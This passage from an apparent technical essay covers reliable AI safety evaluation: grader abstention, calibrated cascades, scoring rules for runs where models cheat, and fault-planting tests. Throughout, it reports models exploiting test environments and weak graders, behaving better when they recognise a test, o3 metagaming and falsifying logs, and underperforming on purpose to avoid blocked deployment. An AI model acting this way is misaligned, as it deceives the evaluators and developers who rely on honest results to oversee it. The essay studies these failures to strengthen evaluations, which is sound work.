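One response to unreliable labels is to remove the prompts that cause them. *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) did this in a test of Aymara AI, a commercial evaluation tool that Contreras helped to develop. The tool wrote 250 prompts, 25 for each of ten safety policies, and graded the answers from 20 models. A second AI system then checked the answers to each prompt to see whether the grader had applied the policy consistently. It found problems with 24 prompts, and Contreras removed them and their 480 answers.

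Every model lost the same prompts, and Contreras published the full list of them, both good practice. But the losses were uneven across policies. The policy on unqualified professional advice lost five of its 25 prompts, while those on illegal activities and malicious use lost none. On the 20 advice prompts that remained, the models gave safe answers 53.8% of the time on average. Over all 25, the figure could have been anywhere from 43% to 63%, depending on the five missing results.

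The removal also limits the evidence that the grader is reliable. A person who couldn't see the tool's labels graded 226 of the remaining answers and agreed with the tool on 93% of them. That figure doesn't cover the answers Contreras had already removed because the grader seemed unreliable on them.

Even on the remaining answers, the check was too small to support the lowest unsafe rates. The published precision and recall imply about 9 false alarms among 146 safe answers, a rate of 6% with an interval of about 3% to 11%. The average unsafe rate on misinformation was only 4.3%. By the gate above, the tool should withhold that score, while the overall average of 26.8% would pass. The grader may well raise fewer false alarms on misinformation than on other subjects, but showing this would take a separate check.

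### When a grader should abstain

Removing a whole prompt discards clear answers along with unclear ones. For example, a flat refusal is easy to label even if the request was ambiguous. A grader that can abstain on individual answers discards fewer clear answers, provided it abstains on the unclear ones.

Research on this problem, known as selective prediction, goes back at least to *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), in which Chow described the best rule for deciding when a pattern recognition system should abstain. If a wrong label carries a penalty of 1 and abstaining carries a penalty of c, the system should abstain whenever the chance that its label is wrong exceeds c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of c = 0.2. With c = 0.2, a safety grader following this rule would label an answer unsafe if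 the chance that it is unsafe is above 80%, label it safe if that chance is below 20%, and abstain in between.

In safety tests, one of the two mistakes is often worse than the other, so the same reasoning gives different thresholds for the two labels. Suppose a missed unsafe answer carries a penalty of 10, a false alarm 1, and a human review 0.5. The grader should label an answer safe only if the chance that it is unsafe is below 5%, but can label it unsafe once that chance is above 50%.

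Abstaining more often reduces errors but leaves fewer labels. Researchers describe this as a trade-off between coverage, the share of cases that get a label, and risk, the share of those labels that are wrong. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) notes that Chow proved his rule optimal when the true probabilities are known.

Nobody knows the true probability that a language model's grade is correct. The model can report 90% confidence and be right 75% of the time. Chow's rule has a grader abstain when its confidence falls below a set threshold, but *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that this no longer gives the best trade-off between wrong grades and abstentions when the probabilities contain errors. The tester therefore needs human labels to measure how often the grader is right at a given level of confidence.

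### Choosing a threshold from labelled answers

Suppose people have labelled 500 answers, and the tester wants no more than 10% of the grader's accepted labels to be wrong. For each possible confidence threshold, the tester counts the answers on which the grader is at least that confident, and how many of those it labelled wrongly.

| Confidence threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error | Upper bound (90% confidence) |
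|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 100 | 4 | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 13 | 6.5% | 9.3% |
| 0.85 | 300 | 25 | 8.3% | 10.8% |

Based on the observed error rate alone, the tester would choose a threshold of 0.85, but 25 errors in 300 are also compatible with a true error rate above 10%. The safer procedure starts at a high threshold and lowers it step by step, stopping before the upper bound on the true error rate passes 10%. This gives a threshold of 0.90 and a coverage of 40%. The starting threshold must accept at least 22 answers, because with fewer, the upper bound stays above 10% even if there are no errors.

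Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, applied this procedure to language models that choose the better of two texts. Their system works in three steps:

1. It estimates confidence by asking the grader the same question several times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences. If these "simulated annotators" disagree, confidence is low.
2. It uses about 500 human-labelled comparisons to set a threshold for each grader, as in the table above.
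3. It sends each comparison to a cheap grader first. If that grader is below its threshold, a stronger one tries, and if the strongest is also below its threshold, the system abstains.

The first step matters because models tend to be overconfident. On one dataset, this step cut the average gap between GPT-4's confidence and its accuracy from 0.217 to 0.095. Better confidence estimates let the system accept more comparisons at the same level of risk, but they don't make the guarantee stronger.

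Jung and colleagues then repeated the experiment on 1,000 random splits of the data. They counted how often the accepted labels reached the target agreement with people, set at 90% for summaries and 85% for chatbot answers.

| Method | Summaries: coverage | Summaries: runs that met the target | Chatbot answers: coverage | Chatbot answers: runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 labels everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
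| GPT-4, confidence threshold set equal to the target | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4, threshold chosen from the observed error | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Calibrated cascade | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

The second row shows the results of accepting every label with at least 85% or 90% confidence, which failed almost every time on chatbot answers. The methods in the last two rows accepted similar shares of the comparisons, but the cascade met the target far more often, largely because it used the upper bound instead of the observed error. Its success rate of about 91% also agrees with the theory, since Jung and colleagues allowed a 10% chance of failure.

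The system's abstentions seemed justified. On average, 90% of people agreed with the majority on the comparisons it accepted, compared with 82% on those it declined. The system also met the target when the chatbots in the labelled set differed from those in the test.

Instead of using a stronger grader, an evaluation tool can give its grader more information. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) let an uncertain grader of factual answers search the web and try again. The grader abstains only if it is still uncertain. A safety grader could similarly consult the full text of a policy or a chemistry reference. Their standard version searches many pairs of thresholds for the one with the highest coverage, but the statistical guarantee applies to a pair fixed in advance. They also report a more cautious version that corrects for the search.

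### Where the guarantee falls short

Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, tested Jung and colleagues' method on more datasets and graders and found that it did less well. The method relies on the grader generally making fewer mistakes when it is more confident, but Jin and colleagues found cases in which this was not true. They trained a small neural network to rank answers by confidence more accurately, using examples in which the grader had agreed or disagreed with people.

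They ran each method 1,000 times on four datasets with two cascades of graders, aiming for 85% agreement. Simple confidence cut-offs met the target in 0% to 36% of runs. The new network beat every other method on all four datasets. With one cascade, it met the target in more than 90% of runs on two of them.

HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgments about which of two answers is more helpful or harmless, is the closest of the datasets to safety testing. On it, even the new network met the target in only 52% of runs with one cascade and 43% with the other, though the procedure allowed only a 10% chance of failure. Jin and colleagues attribute this to poorly ordered confidence, but their results don't rule out other causes. Developers of a tool that uses calibrated abstention should therefore test the threshold on a second set of human labels before relying on it.

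An overall agreement target is also too weak for a safety score. If 5% of answers are unsafe, a grader that labels everything "safe" agrees with people 95% of the time. It would meet a 90% target without ever abstaining, but miss every unsafe answer. The tester needs separate limits on missed unsafe answers and on false alarms, and the limit on false alarms has to be well below the unsafe rate.

The score can be wrong even when every accepted label is correct, because the guarantee doesn't cover the answers on which the grader abstained. Suppose 22 of the 440 answers in the example are unsafe, and the grader abstains on the 100 hardest, which include 15 of the 22. It labels the other 340 correctly and finds 7 unsafe answers. The reported unsafe rate is 7 of 340, or 2.1%, while the true rate is 5.0%.

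### Sending the hard answers to people

Human graders can remove this bias. If people label the 100 difficult answers and find the 15 unsafe ones, the total is 22 out of 440 again. If labelling all 100 is too expensive, they can label a random 50 and double the unsafe count from that sample. This adds uncertainty of about 1.6 percentage points to the overall score. The 50 have to be random because choosing the easiest ones would bring the bias back.

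This saves work only if the evaluation is large enough. At the 56% coverage that Jung and colleagues achieved on summaries, people would label about 195 of the 440 answers, plus 500 to set the threshold, which is more than the 440 labels needed to grade the whole run by hand. For 20 models with 440 answers each, the total would be about 4,400 human labels instead of 8,800, if one threshold works for all 20 models.

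The human graders shouldn't see the model's label before choosing their own, because it tends to pull people towards it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the model's label. At least two people should read each difficult answer, because people often disagree on these too. If they can't settle 10 of the 100, the tool can publish bounds 2.3 points apart.

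## When the tested model's behaviour spoils the test

If the tested model cheated, or behaved differently because it recognised the test, better grading and extra requests can't repair the run. The tester may have a full set of correctly labelled answers that are still poor evidence of what the model can do or how it will act in use.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI had not yet released, on the software tasks METR uses to measure time horizons. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software.

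METR normally marks such attempts as failures. This time it also calculated what would happen under two other rules.

| Treatment of the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Beyond 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same runs. Each interval covers only the uncertainty that remains after METR chooses a rule, so a reader who sees only "5 to 40 hours" can't tell that another rule gives an estimate of 270. More tasks of the same kind would narrow the intervals, but the model would presumably cheat on those too, so the estimates would stay far apart.

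The rule also changes how the model compares with its rivals. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol, at 11.3 hours, is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The model would be far ahead of Opus 4.6 at 270 hours.

Each rule can reasonably be defended. A model that cheats has not done the task as set, which is why METR usually records a failure. But the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, and an evaluator worried about dangerous abilities may prefer to assume it could. Leaving out the cheating attempts avoids both assumptions. Here, it also left METR without data for several of the long tasks that were most informative, and the upper end of the interval rose to more than five years of full-time work.

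METR did not consider any of the three numbers "a robust measurement" of the model's capabilities. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that it would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This evidence is weaker than a direct measurement, because the developer supplied the scores and a trend can't show whether a particular model departs from it. It can support a rough claim such as "not far ahead", but not a number of hours.

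METR's independence was also limited. OpenAI reviewed the post before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk based on non-public information. METR reports that the review did not change any of its conclusions.

### A gate for scoring rules

A tool can check for this problem in any evaluation. Before the run, the tester lists the scoring rules that fit the claim. After the run, the tool applies each rule to the same results and checks whether all the rules lead to the same decision.

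Suppose a developer gives an agent 200 tasks to test whether it could help with serious cyberattacks, and plans to add safeguards if the success rate is above 25%. The agent solves 40 tasks within the rules, cheats on 20 and fails the other 140.

| Treatment of the 20 cheating attempts | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40 / 200 | 20.0% |
| Leave them out | 40 / 180 | 22.2% |
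| Count them as successes | 60 / 200 | 30.0% |

The three rules lead to different decisions about whether the agent passes the limit, so the tool should withhold the single score and publish the range from 20% to 30% instead. If the limit were 35%, all three rules would lead to the same decision, and the tool could publish 20% alongside the other two figures.

Reporting a range would not make the GPT-5.6 Sol result reliable. The upper end is far above 16 hours, the longest time horizon METR trusts its tasks to measure. The lower end is doubtful too, because all three rules count any cheating METR failed to detect as a success. The tool should therefore mark the result "withheld". METR did print the numbers with its disclaimer, which seems better than printing 11.3 hours alone because readers can see how much the result depends on the rule.

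The gate would be useless if any conceivable rule could trigger it, so a rule belongs on the list only if it fits the registered claim. If the developer claims to report the share of tasks that the agent solved without cheating, then counting cheating as success is a mistake, and the 20% figure stands. Counting it is harder to rule out when the claim is about what the agent could do, because in a cyber test, finding a fault in the test software may take the very skill that the developer wants to measure.

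The same check works for choices unrelated to cheating. Khan and Hadfield-Menell's five grading methods gave average unsafe rates from 12% to 97% for the same answers. That result would fail the gate unless the claim named one definition of "unsafe".

Often the choice hardly matters. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a correction to the model's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. Better detection turned up three more cases in which the model had reached the answer in an unintended way. Anthropic marked them as wrong, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. (Its earlier checks had presumably caught other cases, so this is not the full effect of cheating on the score.)

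In a multi-agent version of the test, Anthropic flagged 11 cases, blocked the leaked answers and reran those questions. The model still got eight right, so the score fell by 0.24 points, whereas marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9. Closing the loophole and rerunning the task is the best treatment where possible, because it measures what the model can do without the loophole, which can only be guessed under the other rules. This is harder with agents that can write and run code. NIST notes that they have many ways to find unintended solutions, so an agent may simply find another loophole after one is closed.

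When the tool withholds an ability score, it should still publish how often the model cheated, which is a finding about the model's behaviour. METR believes this rate also depends on the prompts in the agent software and the exact wording of the tasks. Comparing the rates of different models is therefore fair only if the prompts and wording were the same.

A low cheating rate is not good news if the model behaved well because it recognised the test. In December 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reported findings that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic were far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. METR had already written that it could become more worried if later models showed much less bad behaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating partly reassuring because OpenAI had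 noticed and reported it.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers or work against them, faced this problem with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave it an early version of the model on 24 January 2026 and another version two days later. In preliminary testing, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, meaning severe behaviour against the developer's intentions, but the model very often produced text saying it was being tested.

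Apollo decided that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. It expected these to take significant time, so it gave no formal assessment. In a joint statement for the system card, Apollo and Anthropic made clear that readers should not take the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment. Anthropic, which released the model based on other evidence, described the engagement as inconclusive.

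A short calculation shows why "we found nothing" can be worth so little. Suppose a well-aligned model would pass the tests 99% of the time. Suppose also that a badly aligned model would pass 20% of the time if it didn't recognise them, but 95% of the time if it did. (These figures are only illustrative.) A pass multiplies the odds that the model is well aligned by

0.99 / 0.20 = about 5 if a badly aligned model would not recognise the tests,

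0.99 / 0.95 = about 1.04 if it would.

With a factor of 1.04, the tester learns almost nothing. Running ten times as many tests may not help, because a model that recognises one test will probably recognise the others.

Apollo withheld its result entirely. It gave no verdict, explained why, and warned against reading the missing result as good news. UK AISI instead published a flagged result for the same model, Opus 4.6. It spent three working days testing whether an early version would sabotage AI safety research and found no instances, but warned that evaluation awareness complicated the result's validity. The model mentioned being evaluated in only 2.3% of its interactions, which gave UK AISI some reason to be less worried, but the same testing produced strong evidence that this figure is a poor guide to the model's awareness.

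### Measuring awareness

Testers usually begin with the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. A second model reads this reasoning and counts the runs in which the tested model mentions a test. In March 2026, OpenAI published such counts for a part of its o3 model's training that aimed only to improve capabilities. During that training, the share of alignment test runs in which o3 wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. The share of capability test runs in which it wrote this stayed at zero.

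The count depends on what the reader looks for. OpenAI also measured a wider category it calls metagaming, which is reasoning about monitoring or scoring outside the scenario the model has been given. As training went on, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" in this reasoning, and researchers had to read a great deal of text by hand to notice. A search for "test" or "evaluation" would have missed those passages.

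Testers can also ask the model directly whether a conversation is a test. UK AISI showed three Claude models its own simulated conversations along with data from real use, and asked which were tests.

| | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentioned being evaluated without a prompt | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
| Picked the test out of two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognised a single conversation as a test | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |

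Guessing would give 50% in the second row. The third row is harder to interpret without knowing how often each model mistook a real conversation for a test, but the jump for Opus 4.6 is large. Opus 4.6 was the best of the three at recognising tests and mentioned them least. Anthropic reached much the same view after finding in its own work that the model was often aware of being tested without saying so.

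A model may recognise a test when asked without acting on that knowledge. To measure the effect on behaviour, a tester can run the same task in two versions, one of which looks more like a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task with a tempting forbidden shortcut and began one version of the prompt with "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

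The study took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The runs were expensive, so peralice tried only one added line, the one that had looked most revealing in earlier work. But a further check supports the result. Fable 5.2 cheated very little in most of the environments in peralice's own benchmark of such traps, yet it exploited a flawed grader on an ordinary programming task. In peralice's judgement, the model lied, overclaimed and exploited weak graders about as much as Claude Opus 5.5, which cheated about three times as often on the benchmark. If that is right, much of the apparent improvement came from recognising the traps.

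At OpenAI, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable situations from real use (*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*). All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that someone was evaluating it made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose substantially raised its success rate if the stated purpose was correct and substantially lowered it if the stated purpose was wrong. The models that most often wrote down a wrong guess about the purpose had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

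These findings can be reconciled. The line that peralice added mentions that the benchmark "measures agent behaviour", so it gave Fable 5.2 a hint about the test's purpose as well as its existence. The models and tasks also differed. Hsu and Arnesen's result matters for any gate because it shows that recognising a test can make a model look worse as well as better. A tester therefore can't assume that a model will behave unsafely at least as often in real use as it does in a test it recognises.

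Developers have a third kind of evidence, from inside the model. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features that each tend to correspond to one concept. It built pairs of texts that differed in a chosen concept, such as evaluation awareness, and looked for features that responded to the difference. It could then check whether those features were active in a conversation even when the model wrote nothing about a test. Anthropic also suppressed the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness and ran behavioural tests. If a model behaves worse under suppression, recognising the test was probably improving its score.

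Such probes need checking too, because a feature that responds to tests may also respond to fiction or exam questions, and suppressing it may disturb other parts of the model's reasoning. These methods also require access to the model's internals, which outside testers usually don't have.

### Why silence does not validate a test

The simplest gate would withhold a score if the model mentioned the test in more than, say, 5% of runs. Applied to UK AISI's figures, it would withhold the results for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 but publish those for Opus 4.6, even though Opus 4.6 was best at telling tests from real use.

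Dropping the runs in which the model mentions a test does not help much either. Suppose a model recognises 60 of 100 scenarios as tests and behaves well in all 60. It misbehaves in four of the other 40, which are otherwise similar, so its misbehaviour rate when it doesn't suspect a test is 10%.

| Model mentions the test in | Score over all 100 runs | Score without those runs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 runs | 4 / 100 = 4.0% | 4 / 80 = 5.0% |
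| 2 runs | 4 / 100 = 4.0% | 4 / 98 = 4.1% |

In the second row, the model mentions the test in only 2% of runs, so the tester would trust the score more. But the model recognised as many scenarios as before, and the published rate is still less than half of 10%.

Something like this may happen in training. One of OpenAI's tests checks whether a model will falsify a log to avoid penalties. Between the end of o3's capability training and its release, metagaming in this test fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and bad behaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had started to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing about the scoring. But in a test built around an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

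Apollo met the same ambiguity when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer, the model mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did, and OpenAI warned in its system card that the model might have recognised the tests without saying so. METR had seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, so the low count in Apollo's tests is weak evidence that the model didn't recognise them.

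High verbalised awareness is still a useful warning, as it was for Apollo with Opus 4.6, and a tool can treat it as a reason to withhold a score. But the tool should never treat a low count of such statements as a pass.

### Would any alignment score survive?

One objection to an awareness gate is that it would withhold nearly every alignment score for the most capable models, which people most need to know about. Several findings support this objection. In Anthropic's comparison using Petri, its public auditing tool, Claude models showed more awareness than models from other developers. The Information reported that Anthropic's Mythos mentioned being tested more often than its predecessors did. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few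 months.

The objection is strongest against a gate that withholds a score just because the model recognises the test. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that such a gate would be too strict, because models don't always behave differently when they know they are being tested. A better gate compares the score across versions of the test, in the same way as the gate for scoring rules. On peralice's figures, Fable 5.2's cheating rate would fail this gate, because it could be 34% or 7% depending on one line in the prompt. Fable 5.1's would pass, because 57% and 53% lead to the same conclusion.

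Comparing scores with and without a line telling the model it is being tested doesn't work if the model recognises the test in both versions. The line then adds no information, and the two scores will agree even though both are misleading. The tester therefore needs either a version that the model can't easily tell from real use, or a test with the model's internal representations of being tested suppressed. Without either, the tool should report "withheld" for any claim about behaviour in real use.

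One answer to the objection is to build more realistic tests, and current tests have a lot of room for improvement. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with its coding agent and about 0.03% of the replies in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. In some of its alignment tests, the rate was above 50%. The samples came from different models, and part of the gap may come from the dilemmas in the tests, which are rare in ordinary work. Still, the tests evidently don't look much like normal use. The level of realism needed also keeps changing. UK AISI's simulations were meant to resemble real deployment, and Opus 4.6 still picked them out four times in five.

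A more promising approach is to use data from real conversations. In what OpenAI calls deployment simulation, researchers take user conversations with an earlier model and have the new model respond instead. Using this method, they found that GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to in about 0.25% of coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) treats evaluation awareness as a question of external validity, meaning whether a test result holds outside the test. It also describes the shortcomings of fixed tests, deployment simulation, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial audits.

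Real conversations work well for measuring common faults but not rare, serious ones. To show that some kind of sabotage happens in fewer than one conversation in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 conversations without a case. Even that many would not help if the model commits sabotage only when it has an unusual opportunity and predicts with confidence that nobody will notice. UK AISI raised this possibility about its own tests.

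Outside testers also rarely have this kind of data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) lists evaluation awareness among the reasons testing a finished model shortly before release is not enough. Apollo called for evaluators to have the same access as a company's employees. Two months later, it announced a pilot in which six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months and study models during training, evaluation and internal use (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Among other things, they will examine whether they could detect a model's reasoning about subverting its controls. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. The pilot should give Apollo better evidence than two early versions of a model a few days apart would, though it depends on OpenAI's cooperation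 and covers only one company.

The remaining option is to claim less. A tool could report that an early version of Opus 4.6 did not sabotage research in the scenarios tested, which UK AISI's result supports. It could still withhold a rate for real use, which the result doesn't support. A developer can also base its argument on what a model can't do. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 includes a separate argument that the model could not undermine its alignment assessment, based partly on the model's limited reliability in complex tasks. Such an argument needs evidence that the model isn't hiding its abilities. When OpenAI told the released version of o3 that a high score would block its deployment, the model misbehaved in 10.8% of runs of a test designed to detect deliberate underperformance.

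For the 500-request run, a claim limited to requests like these may be enough. Someone who wants help with a crime could send the same words through the same interface, so the model has fewer clues that it is being tested than it would in an invented office with planted documents. The tester can check whether the model responds differently to real use by rewriting some of the requests in the style of real user messages and comparing the unsafe rates for the two versions. If the rates agree, and nothing else suggests that the model treats the set as a test, the tester can keep the claim. It would not cover the same model's behaviour as an agent with access to a company's files.

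## Choosing how strict the rule is, and testing it

Any rule will sometimes lead the tool to withhold a sound score or publish a false one. A stricter rule lets fewer false scores through but withholds more sound ones, so the tester needs a way to choose how strict to make it and to check how often the tool makes each mistake.

### The cost of each mistake

Suppose a buyer will reject any model with an unsafe rate above 10%. If the tool wrongly reports that a model is below that limit, the buyer may deploy something dangerous, which counts as a loss of 20 units. If the tool wrongly reports that a model is above the limit, the buyer rejects a good model, which counts as a loss of 3. Withholding the score counts as a loss of 1, since the buyer has to run another test or decide without one.

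Let p be the chance that the true rate is above the limit. The expected costs are then

20 × p for reporting "below the limit",

3 × (1 − p) for reporting "above the limit",

1 for withholding.

The tool should therefore withhold a reassuring result with more than a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong, but an alarming one only if that chance exceeds 1 in 3. This applies Chow's rule for single labels to a whole score.

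When the tool should withhold a score depends heavily on the penalty assigned to withholding. At 2 units, the limits would rise to 10% and 67%. Above about 2.6 units, the tool should never withhold, because the better of the two reports would always carry a smaller penalty. People who argue for publishing rough numbers are in effect claiming that withholding does more harm than it appears to. A developer and a hospital would also choose different penalties, so the tool should publish p where it can so that readers can apply their own.

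The calculation below is for a harm category with 40 graded answers. It assumes that the grader makes no mistakes and that every unsafe rate was equally plausible before the run.

| Unsafe answers out of 40 | Chance that the true rate is above 10% | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | Publish "below the limit" |
| 1 | 7% | Withhold |
| 2 | 21% | Withhold |
| 3 | 40% | Withhold |
| 4 | 61% | Withhold |
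| 5 | 78% | Publish "above the limit" |

With two unsafe answers, the tool withholds the result "below the limit", which has a 21% chance of being wrong, but with five it publishes "above the limit", which has a 22% chance of being wrong.

### What the asymmetry does to the record

This protects users, but it also distorts the published results. Take 100 categories in which a model's true unsafe rate is 5% and 100 in which it is 20%, each tested with 40 requests. On average, the rule gives these results:

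| True unsafe rate | Published as below 10% | Withheld | Published as above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 | 82 | 5 |
| 20% | 0 | 8 | 92 |

No dangerous category passes as safe. But 97 of the 110 published results are unfavorable, although half of the categories are good, so a reader who doesn't know the rule would conclude that the model fails almost everywhere. Of the 90 blanks, 82 are good categories, so a blank is mildly reassuring to anyone who knows the rule.

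The costs and both thresholds therefore have to be public, and fixed before the run like any other gate. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* similarly argues that forensic examiners should not adjust the standard of proof from case to case, and that those who do should at least disclose it, so that people who rely on their reports understand the risk of error.

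Larger samples remove most of the distortion. With 440 requests per category instead of 40, the tool would publish a reassuring result for about 99 of the 100 good categories.

### Planting faults

The formula covers only errors to which the tester can assign a probability. It can't give the probability that the grader broke or that the harness called the wrong model. To learn how well the gates catch such faults, the tester has to cause them on purpose.

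The tester starts with runs known to be sound, breaks copies of them in one known way each, and counts what the tool does. An invented example:

| Runs | Number | Withheld | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader labels every answer safe | 20 | 19 | 1 |
| Answers cut off partway | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Requests go to an older model | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| **All faulty runs** | **60** | **51** | **9** |
| Sound runs | 60 | 6 | 54 |

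The tool misses 15% of the faults and withholds scores for 10% of the sound runs. The overall miss rate obscures a serious weakness with truncated answers, which account for eight of the nine misses. The tool caught every wrong-model fault in the test, but its true miss rate for them could still be as high as 14%, as with Zhu and Chang's 20 components.

The sound runs in the test need to be chosen as carefully as the broken ones. *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery* (2026) tested whether an agent could distinguish a faulty checking program from unusual data. The researchers made 20 bad structures pass the check in some batches of 200 files, and made 6 or 12 valid ones fail in others. They also included 15 unmodified batches, some with statistics resembling those of the faulty ones. In a safety test, the equivalent of such a lookalike batch would be a sound run of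 a model that really does refuse everything or give very short answers. If every sound run looks ordinary, the test will understate how often the tool withholds valid scores.

A planted fault must also have an effect. Cutting answers at 200 words changes nothing if the model never writes more than 50. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) compares each faulty run with a fault-free one to confirm that the intended symptom appears. When it didn't, the researchers fixed how they planted the fault instead of dropping the case, because dropping cases would have biased the test toward easy ones.

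A planted fault can also be too easy to recognise. *CatchBench* (2026) planted one fault in each of 188 records of agents at work. A simple method that looked only for a side effect of the planting ranked all 188 faults first and flagged none of the 188 clean originals. This perfect score is not evidence that the method can detect real faults, which would not carry the same side effect. A safety tester should therefore truncate answers at varying points and in varying proportions. Otherwise, a gate could learn to spot answers of exactly 200 words.

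Some gates turn out to pass everything. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), researchers ran 16 deliberately broken programs through their own tests, recorded what the tests missed, repaired the tests and ran the programs again. One of their 13 hidden checks passed every program they tried, correct or broken. A gate like that reassures readers of a report but gives them no information. After repairing one, the tester needs new faults, because the old ones can show only that the repair worked on them.

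Real breakdowns are a good source of faults to plant. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes a script that applied whichever parts of a code change fitted, discarded the rest and ran the tests anyway. Partial failures like this are worth planting because the run finishes and produces normal-looking numbers. For graders, *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserts a single known error into an otherwise unchanged medical answer and has the same grader score both versions. A safety tester could similarly add one dangerous step to a harmless answer.

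None of this measures how the tool handles faults nobody has thought of. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) judged an auditing tool by how many of 12 confirmed defects it found in a benchmark, and acknowledged that the benchmark might contain others.

### How common the faults are

The two error rates don't settle how strict the tool should be, because that also depends on how often real runs go wrong. Suppose the tester can choose between the rule in the table and a stricter one that misses only 5% of faults but withholds 30% of sound runs. If every missed fault produces a falsely reassuring score, and sound runs produce correct ones, the costs per 1,000 runs are:

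| Rule | 10% of runs faulty | 2% of runs faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 2,000 | 400 |
| Tested rule | 475 | 175 |
| Stricter rule | 465 | 333 |

When 10% of runs are faulty, the two rules lead to almost the same loss. At 2%, the loss from the stricter rule is nearly twice as large, because it withholds almost 300 sound scores to catch two more faults. If fewer than about six runs in 1,000 were faulty, even the tested rule would cause more loss than it prevented. Testers should therefore count the faults they find in routine work, because without that count they could think a strict rule is prudent when it is mostly withholding sound scores.

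### A gate that documentation could pass

A gate can also be too lenient about the kind of evidence it accepts. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) rates how well a released AI agent is built, on a scale from 0 to 7 "stripes". Language models judge 40 capabilities from the agent's code and documentation, and fixed rules convert the ratings into a level. An agent gets no stripes unless it passes a basics gate with four requirements: its purpose is documented, other people can run it, its tools have clear descriptions, and its published files contain no secret keys.

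Naik and colleagues applied the scheme to 30 public agents without running any of them. Of the 22 that passed the basics gate, 20 relied on documentation alone for at least one requirement. For ten of those 20, documentation was the only evidence that other people could run the agent. Written instructions are weak evidence of this because they may no longer work. When Naik and colleagues recalculated the levels, accepting documentation as evidence only of an agent's purpose, 12 of the 30 agents changed level. They plan to replace the written evidence by trying to start each agent.

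Planted faults would expose the difference. A repository whose start command fails could pass the original requirement if its instructions read well. The requirement about secret keys is harder to pass by mistake. When Naik and colleagues planted a key in a test file, their software lowered a judge's rating of "strong" protection to zero. The same choice arises when a safety tool checks which model it tested. The model identifier in the provider's replies is better evidence than the name in the tester's configuration file, which is documentation and would look correct even if the requests went to the wrong endpoint.

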